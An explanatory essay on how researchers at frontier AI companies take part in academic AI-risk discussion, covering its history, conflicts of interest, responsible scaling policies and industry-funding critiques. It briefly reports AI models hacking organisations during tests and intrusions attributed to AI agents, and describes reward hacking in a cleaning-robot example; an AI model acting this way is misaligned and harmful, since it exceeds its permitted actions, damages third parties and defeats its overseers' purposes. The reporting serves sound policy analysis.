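# Company researchers in academic discussions of AI risk

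## How company and university researchers came to discuss AI risk together

A few companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies employ people who study how AI could cause harm and who take part in academic discussion of the subject. They write papers with professors, speak on panels, help to run workshops, advise students and sign joint statements, such as the 2023 one on extinction risk. They often have the most direct access to the systems under discussion, and their employers earn money from those systems.

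A company researcher is someone who works for a frontier developer and does or discusses research on AI risk. A university researcher is someone whose main job is at a university, even if a company pays for some of their work or gives them a second job. Nonprofit research groups and their donors make up much of the rest of the field.

### The safety and ethics communities

People who study the harms of AI fall roughly into two communities. The AI safety community works mainly on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as systems that deceive their operators. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and the harms AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describe it as strongly influenced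 by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the causes where money does the most good. They trace ethics research to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. When a system does damage, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the social arrangements behind the data and the deployment.

Ethics researchers have long objected that a focus on speculative catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Researchers on the engineering side reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a training pipeline.

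Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. This figure is higher because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but also once in each group's own figure. The separation is far from complete, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

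*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how much each engaged with the other community, and classified 95.4% as disengaged. A technical paper that never mentions the other field scores at the bottom of the scale, so the figure probably reflects indifference more than hostility. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational.

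Ethics and safety researchers also meet in different places. Ethics researchers have two main peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT and AIES, which both began in 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, and much of their newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. They meet at general machine learning conferences and at workshops, some of them invitation-only. Companies therefore probably have more room to host meetings and publish work in safety than in ethics.

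### From MIRI to Asilomar

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, about 25 years ago. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom, at Oxford, popularised the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a powerful machine that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, puts it in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. DeepMind was more welcoming, and in the early 2010s it offered people interested in the subject more resources and research time than universities could.

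The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, brought company and university researchers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee: six professors, the three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. The organisers admitted no media and promised that nobody's remarks would be repeated outside the conference without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they did not make the conference public until it had ended. An evening panel that included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction.

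Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter and a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group whose members attended, noted that these documents reflected many of the priorities participants had discussed. Company staff therefore contributed to an early public attempt to say what the field should study, but it is hard to tell how much, because the discussions were confidential.

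A joint paper the next year did more to give the field a technical programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six authors: three at Google Brain (a Google research group), one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. They used a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

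- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for a mess-free room by switching off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot must decide which stray objects are rubbish, though it can only rarely ask their owners.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
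- **Distributional shift:** the robot learns its habits in an office and then works on a factory floor.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence aside, arguing that discussion of extreme scenarios could become speculative and imprecise and that practical problems with current methods were a more productive place to start. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with defining the technical agenda from which later work on alignment and control grew. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original five problems with real deployments and looked for what their definitions had missed.

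In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting, the Asilomar conference, which produced a list of 23 principles for AI. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists six people on the panel about the technical research agenda: one from OpenAI, one from DeepMind, one with posts at both DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, one from that institute alone, one from MIRI, and only one from a university, Stanford. No AI company appears among the sponsors of either meeting. The money came from individuals, such as the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and from nonprofit and academic bodies. Any influence the companies had at these events came mainly through the people on the committees and the stage.

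### Frontier research moves into the companies

At the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, a university group could still hope to build a leading system. Even a few years later, according to Transformer, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars.

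Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that companies produced 87 of 95 notable models from 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. The research group Epoch AI judges which models are notable, choosing them for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates, so the figures don't cover all models. They also don't cover papers about risk. They do show that companies own most of the models that risk researchers want to study. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check claims about safety.

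In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe the same shift across AI research and worry about its effect on universities' ability to contest company claims. Krueger says in Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, but that access varies inside the companies too, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

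### How a company takes part

Company researchers join academic discussions of AI risk most visibly through meetings. A researcher who helps to organise a workshop, rather than just adding one voice as an attendee, also has a say in the guest list, the session titles and the choice of speakers. If the event is invitation-only, outsiders may never learn what the alternatives were.

Company and university researchers also write papers together. This gives the university researchers colleagues with engineering experience and perhaps a look at systems that the public cannot inspect, and it lets company staff help choose the question. Mentoring works more slowly, but a mentor who suggests a student's first project may shape what that student works on for years. At the 2017 meeting, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Anna Salamon of CFAR, a training nonprofit, held a panel on educating and mentoring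 safety researchers. Formal programmes now do this on a much larger scale. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years.

Companies can also pay for outside research or give researchers access to their models. Only the developer of a closed model can give more access than ordinary customers get, so this access can matter as much as a grant.

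Some researchers also hold posts at both companies and universities, or move between them. The 2017 Asilomar programme lists Yann LeCun under Facebook and New York University, Francesca Rossi under IBM and the University of Padova, and Jan Leike under the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2026 study of the safety and ethics communities, has posts at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Christiano was listed under Berkeley on the "Concrete Problems" paper in June 2016 and under OpenAI at Asilomar seven months later, so whether he counts as a company or university researcher depends on the date.

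### Conflict of interest, agenda-setting and capture

These ties create conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest in medicine as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. Many people hear the phrase as an accusation, but this definition requires only a risk of undue influence.

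In a hypothetical case, a scientist who owns shares in her employer, a frontier developer, chairs a workshop session on whether to slow AI development. Her primary interest, which her role obliges her to put first, is a fair and well-informed discussion. Her secondary interest is the value of her shares, which a slowdown might reduce. As chair, she decides who speaks first, which objections get a follow-up and when to move on. She has a conflict of interest from the moment she takes the chair, even if everybody later agrees that she ran the session impeccably.

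*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes bias as an inclination to favour certain viewpoints or ways of weighing the evidence. The scientist may have no such bias despite her conflict of interest, while a professor who owns no shares may be very biased. Misconduct means breaking the rules of research, for example by manipulating data or falsifying evidence. Doctoring the notes of the session would be a similar offence. The scientist would be insincere if she spoke against a slowdown while privately thinking it necessary. But she can believe everything she says and still have a conflict of interest, and the National Academies committee adds that a financial interest may sway people without their noticing.

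The committee gives several reasons for not simply judging her on how she chairs. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. People who rely on a professional's judgement often cannot check it, or can do so only after the damage has occurred. Public confidence also matters, and people may not accept even a sound decision if the person who made it stood to gain. Finding that she has a conflict is a judgement about her situation and implies nothing about her character.

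A company researcher might reply that professors also have interests, such as grants, fame, or a theory they have defended for twenty years. The committee counts professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests, but thinks it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money, which is easier to measure. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, distinguish conflicts from other interests more strictly. They ask whether the person could in principle get rid of the interest, whether it pushes in a consistent direction, and whether its effects can spread well beyond one individual. The scientist could sell her shares, but she could not give up her training or her belief that AI will do great good, so on this view only the shares put her in conflict. The test of direction is harder to apply to her than to a doctor running a drug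 trial, because a slowdown that restricted her employer's rivals more than her employer might raise the share price.

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people study and discuss, rather than over the answers. Bero and Grundy give the example of Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship they say turned a field of obesity research towards physical activity and away from nutrition. Even if every study in such a field were honest and correct, the public would still get a lopsided picture. Capture occurs when a field or body meant to examine an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. It is a much stronger charge than conflict of interest, and a list of shareholdings cannot prove it. Someone who alleges capture has to show what the field's researchers stopped asking or saying, and that the industry benefited.

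### Four positions on taking part

Some people think company researchers should take part freely in these discussions. They argue that the developers have the models and many of the people who understand them, so a discussion without their staff would rest on guesswork. They also think open argument is a good enough check on what those staff say.

Others may not object to individual company researchers, but they want less of the field's money and fewer of its priorities to come from the industry. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reproduces part of a 2023 essay in *Science* that called the leading technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. The essay added that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in that agenda while cutting the teams working on harms from their existing systems.

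Another group, including some of the people most worried about catastrophe, wants to keep away from the developers. They fear "safetywashing", in which safety work makes companies look respectable while they keep building more powerful models at full speed. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organising director at the campaign group PauseAI US, draws a lesson from climate campaigning: "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative."

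The remaining position is to **take part under rules**, such as disclosure (a public statement of pay, shares, funding or special access) and recusal (stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest). Bero and Grundy outline a version for panels that award medical research grants. The chair has no financial conflicts, fewer than half of the members have any, and those members leave the room when a relevant application comes up. At the invented workshop, the rule about chairs would only mean that someone without shares ran the session. The rule about leaving the room would have a bigger drawback, because it would also exclude the scientist from the discussion she came to inform. A milder rule would let her declare her shares and speak from the floor.

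## The case for including developers' researchers

People who want company researchers in academic discussions of AI risk mainly cite what those researchers know and what their employers can put into practice. They add that many of the researchers took their jobs because they worried about AI, and that professors also have interests at stake.

### Knowledge inside the companies

Before a developer releases a model, its own staff are nearly the only people who can study it. Anthropic (2023) has called work with frontier models essential to finding new ways to reduce the risks. If that is right, a discussion without company researchers will always be a little out of date.

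The companies also hold much of the knowledge about accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which the company announced in July. Google did not report until September, after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a security test in May.

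Outsiders sometimes notice the effects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website in September, the research lab Transluce recognised tactics it had seen from OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. It would probably have needed the developer's own logs to settle the question.

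A critic can accept these arguments and still object that company researchers needn't take part, because companies could show outsiders the models and logs and let them report what they found. Anthropic has already begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the access of an employee. Supporters of including company researchers can reply that outsiders would need help interpreting the logs. Someone who spent a year training a model knows which results were fragile and which tests the team tried and abandoned, and an outsider may not know to ask about them.

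That reply works for people who did the relevant work, but not everyone at a frontier developer did, and some employees reportedly have little more access than academics. Someone who had read the test runs would be useful at a workshop on the Claude break-ins, while a colleague from an unrelated team might know only what Anthropic had published. Even someone who had read them would need the company's permission to talk, and Google's disclosure came four months after the break-ins.

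The access argument is therefore a good reason to invite particular people to explain particular work and answer questions about it. It is a much weaker reason to have company researchers choose the topics or the other speakers, because neither task requires inside knowledge of a model.

### Getting safety ideas adopted

A new safety technique protects nobody until developers use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has based a strategy on this point, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a careful company publishes its safety methods, competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has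 good reason to favor his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. If he is right, university research done without any contact with developers may prove impractical or go unread.

The history of responsible scaling policies is a good test of this argument because the idea began outside the companies. In such a policy, a developer states publicly how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop. METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023.

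METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates the idea with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would test for this ability. If the model had it, the developer would have to prevent users from getting such help and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it could not block the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff, and if it could not prevent the theft, it would have to stop developing further models with that ability until its security improved. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to criticise the policy and check that the company was following it.

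Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

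Within a few months of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks by March 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic also says that the policy pushed it to build better safeguards, such as filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It developed these filters to meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025.

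In less than two years, an idea from METR, a small nonprofit, had changed what large companies did. Its designers knew the companies well. METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky later led work on the third version of Anthropic's policy. This suggests that familiarity with developers helps an idea to spread. It doesn't show that the idea's designers have to work for a developer, since Christiano no longer did.

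#### The end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
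- **Slow governments:** Anthropic had hoped that clear warning signs would bring governments and other companies to act together, and this had mostly not happened.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the competitive reason more bluntly. He told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

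It is debatable how much of a promise Anthropic broke. METR's proposal let a developer continue scaling if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had exhausted every other way of preventing the danger, but the developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to cover a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the pledge had always been conditional, but that many people read it as binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. In a comment that *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had already complained that people were conflating the evaluators' ideal policy with the only real one,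 Anthropic's.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, which it says it could put in place at reasonable cost, but gave up the promise that might one day have made it fall behind in the race. This matters for the adoption argument because developers can turn an outside idea into working protections faster than anybody else, but can also rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, saw an early draft of the new version and told TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He could comment, but Anthropic controlled the policy and had revised it three more times by the end of May.

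Later that year, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and would start training its next one about six weeks late. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it. The original policy was supposed to tie pauses to a model's capabilities and missing protections, but the company's leaders chose the timing and length of this slowdown.

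Laws are another way to get safety ideas adopted. Once a state requires developers to publish a safety framework, they have to write one whether or not their staff have talked with academics. But the laws drew on policies that companies had already tried, as METR had hoped. This supports regular contact between developers and outside researchers while they work out whether an idea is practical, but it is a poor argument for letting developers judge afterwards whether they have kept their commitments.

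Some people also conclude that worried researchers should stay in the companies to argue for safety measures. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this view in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the strategy of urging companies to stop and their staff to quit even if rivals carry on. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, much would depend on whether the companies took safety seriously, and a campaign that drove out their most worried staff would have made things worse. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. If Alexander is right, talking to company researchers is worthwhile even when they reveal nothing new, because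 outsiders may persuade them of something.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Many company researchers say they took their jobs because they feared what AI might do. Sceptics suspect that AI companies use warnings to sell their products, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to run a business. Talk of extinction may also distract from present harms, and the warnings might lead to rules that only a few large companies could meet.

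In October 2026, Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that all of these theories are clearly false. He argued that experts without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

For the views of outside experts, Alexander cites a survey of researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Bengio is the better example of an outside expert, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the danger. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. So a financial interest in an AI company is not necessary for alarm, nor always enough to produce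 it.

The sceptics have a harder time explaining the early warnings. In 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he was debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These men are very unlikely to have invented the danger to sell products that did not yet exist.

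But people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do, and money can affect that choice. In the same 2015 piece, Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who sincerely believes this and then founds a company may easily conclude that his company is among the good guys. Amodei now says that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Many people with no shares in Anthropic might agree with him. But we can't infer from his fears in 2013 whether he would hold the same view of pausing if he ran a university department.

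These early statements also come from three company leaders, while most workshop attendees are ordinary researchers. Alexander's best evidence about staff comes from those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. It is hard to doubt the sincerity of people who risk or give up that much money to speak. But both left, so their example is weaker evidence about the researchers who stayed.

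Mowshowitz has another argument against the marketing theory. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* he says that companies discourage their current staff from discussing the risk of extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. A company that wanted to frighten the public for profit would be unlikely to silence the employees who are most afraid. This is a fair point about motives, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to invite those employees to a workshop, because they may be sincere and still leave out what the organisers most hoped to hear.

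Some critics don't accuse anyone of lying. In Transformer's account of safety-washing, company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile article in a political newsletter, grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but accuses them of wanting to control the technology and says Anthropic's warnings help hype its share offering.

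Warnings don't always cost a company money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later the company announced that it was delaying the release of its next AI model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the share price jumped on the news. One jump is weak evidence, and Amodei described the delays as costly, but readers can no longer safely assume that a company researcher who calls for caution is speaking against their own financial interest.

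Alexander's essay answers the charge of conspiracy well. But the scientist with shares who chairs the workshop session would still have a conflict of interest, however long she had worried about AI. Her sincerity is a good reason to invite her to speak, but it doesn't make her a suitable chair.

### What professors stand to gain

Supporters of including company researchers also point out that academics are not neutral judges. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* makes this case in an essay about an open letter from philosophers. The letter, which quickly drew more than 150 signatories, asks philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to the AI industry. The essay supports the basic request but argues that the letter overlooks other pressures on what philosophers write.

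The essay, citing the philosopher Peter Königs, argues that professional incentives shape which research gets done and who advances. The main pressure comes from publishing, since a philosophy article about AI is far more likely to be published if it criticises the technology than if it praises it. Grants also tend to go to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs more research. Both give researchers a career reason to find fault with AI. The essay adds that chatbots have made teaching harder and may lower the status of people who write and think for a living. It cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

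These interests are real, but mostly much smaller than a company researcher's. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two careers because it sets students against established professionals, but it also leaves out the value of employees' shares. In July 2026, Leicht predicted in *The Flood* that many people who care about AI safety would become "very, very rich" as their employers went public. Anthropic's offering that November raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. Kokotajlo's $2 million gives some idea of what one employee can have at stake, and no single article is worth nearly that much to a philosopher.

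The two interests also work differently. A company's managers can dismiss a researcher or block a paper, and they own shares in the company. Journal referees work at many different universities, and few gain directly when an article criticises AI. But the pressure to publish affects nearly everyone in a field, so if it favours criticism, it can bias a whole literature without anyone noticing a conflict in any single paper. The results of Bero and Grundy's tests are mixed here, because the pressure may push in one direction and have widespread effects, but a scholar can't get rid of it without leaving the profession.

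Königs's point is about philosophy and may not apply to technical research on AI safety. An engineer can build a reputation either by showing that a safeguard works or by breaking one, so it is less clear which conclusions the pressure to publish favors in that field.

The essay also suggests that a few philosophers with industry money keep the literature from becoming even more one-sided. That might be true of a dispute over whether AI is good or bad for society. It is less convincing for discussions of catastrophic risk, where many of the company researchers are worried themselves, so their presence does little to balance a field that is too gloomy about AI. They may differ from professors on whether their employers should keep building it, and they have a larger stake in that question.

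*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* was written by an AI enthusiast who takes no industry money but accepts that readers would have a right to know if that changed. Readers learn something they could not have guessed when an author declares shares, but they would learn nothing from a professor declaring a hope to be published, since every author has that hope. If journals favour criticism of AI, their editors can do more about it by accepting good papers that defend the technology than by requiring declarations of that kind.

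## The case that companies gain undue influence over the field

Critics of company involvement, many of them from the AI ethics community, often accept that company researchers know useful things. They object to how much else the companies supply. They argue that when one industry pays for research, provides the computers and sponsors the conferences, it can bias a whole field without bribing or silencing anyone.

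### The Grey Hoodie study

The best-known version of this argument compares technology companies with tobacco firms. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) ask readers to imagine a health policy conference with more than 10,000 researchers, where tobacco firms paid for much of the event and funded many of the speakers. They argue that nobody in public health would accept this, yet machine learning researchers accept something very similar.

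Critics begin with the history of the tobacco industry. In 1954, when magazines were warning of lung cancer and demand was falling, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration and to cooperate with those who protected it. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and lawyers often chose the projects. They refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

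Abdalla and Abdalla find four aims behind this funding, and look for signs that money from technology companies serves the same ones:

- To look socially responsible. Jurors in a 1990 tobacco trial saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. The technology example is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded in 2016. Some of its outside members complained that they had no power and mainly made it look legitimate.
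- To influence universities and their events. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a University of Toronto law conference after law students there helped to bring charges against a shop for selling tobacco to a minor. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company.
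- To influence what individual scientists study. The tobacco council moved money from the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer. Technology companies give professors grants and awards.
- To find academics who already agree. Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

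The study does not accuse the technology companies of planning any of this. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and no lawsuit had done the same to the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla think the money distorts research whatever the intention. They note that Google itself once dismissed a group's critical research, citing the group's funding from Oracle, a rival.

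To measure how widespread company funding was, they listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and searched their websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies. These included Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist. "Direct funding" meant that a professor had at some point won a grant or award from one of the companies. "Any tie" also included company money for the professor's own PhD or postdoctoral work, and any past job, internship or consultancy.

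| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, as a share of all | Any tie, where known | Any tie, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure excludes 16 ethics authors whose ties the study could not establish. Those 16 probably had fewer ties than the rest, because the study counted a single Google award listed on a website as a "yes" but recorded a "no" only when an author's CV looked complete. The true share of ethics authors with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on how many of the missing authors received it.

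Later writers have tended to drop this qualification. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, writes that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty at a handful of universities had received company money or worked for a company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) refers to a "large majority" of academic computer scientists with company ties, but the study established ties for slightly under half of the professors at four elite departments. The 88% figure also conflicts with the study's breakdown by university, which adds up to 61 professors with ties rather than 75.

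Ethics authors were also no more likely than other AI professors to have direct funding. The companies may have been funding AI research in general, with ethics authors receiving their share. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI professors to show this possibility.

The study is good evidence that ties were common in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but much weaker evidence about their effects. It gives no amounts, counts one internship the same as a decade of grants, and does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. It offers a plausible mechanism. If a company regards fairness as a mathematical problem, a professor who needs a grant has a reason to propose a mathematical project without being asked. To show that this happened, researchers would have to compare professors' choice of topics before and after they took the money.

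### Dependence on company computing and data

Professors can turn down a grant more easily than they can do without the systems they want to study. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation. She previously led Google's Open Research Group and was a professor at New York University, according to Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*.

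Whittaker compares the companies with the Cold War US military, which she says shaped academic research and punished dissenters. This is in some ways a better comparison than the one with the tobacco industry. Scientists could study smoking without a cigarette company's laboratory, whereas many Cold War scientists relied on the military for the means to do their work. The comparison shows how dependence can become control, but showing that this has happened in AI would take separate evidence.

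Her point about dependence has become stronger since 2021 because the companies now build nearly all the leading models. But researchers can download "open-weight" models and study them without anyone's permission, which weakens her point. A Mozilla report from September 2026 estimated that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A university group can therefore use a fairly recent open-weight model to test many claims about AI behaviour, but not to learn what happened during Anthropic's or OpenAI's own test runs.

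*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says it is unusual, among scientific problems of global scale, for the industry that might face regulation to also produce and control the data. Climate scientists, for example, can measure carbon dioxide without relying on oil companies. Abdalla and Abdalla had already conceded that critical work was nearly impossible without access to company systems, so academics who wanted to do good had to accept conflicts of interest. They wanted laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

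Supporters of company researchers also recognize that outsiders depend on companies for access to records, and conclude that company staff should take part in the discussions. Whittaker's argument suggests that their participation would leave this dependence in place. If outsiders had a legal right to the records, they could disagree with the companies without worrying about losing access.

### Who decides what counts as safety

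Companies can also influence a field through its vocabulary. In their 2023 *Science* essay "AI safety on whose terms?", Seth Lazar of the Australian National University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls the alternative "sociotechnical", meaning that researchers study the AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

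Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model that passes every laboratory test, but the nurses are too busy to check its advice. An engineer might try to make the model more accurate. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why the ward was short of staff, who chose the product and who is accountable for mistakes. AI companies rarely employ the people needed to answer these further questions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more generally that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. A Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop that Lazar co-organised adds that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups.

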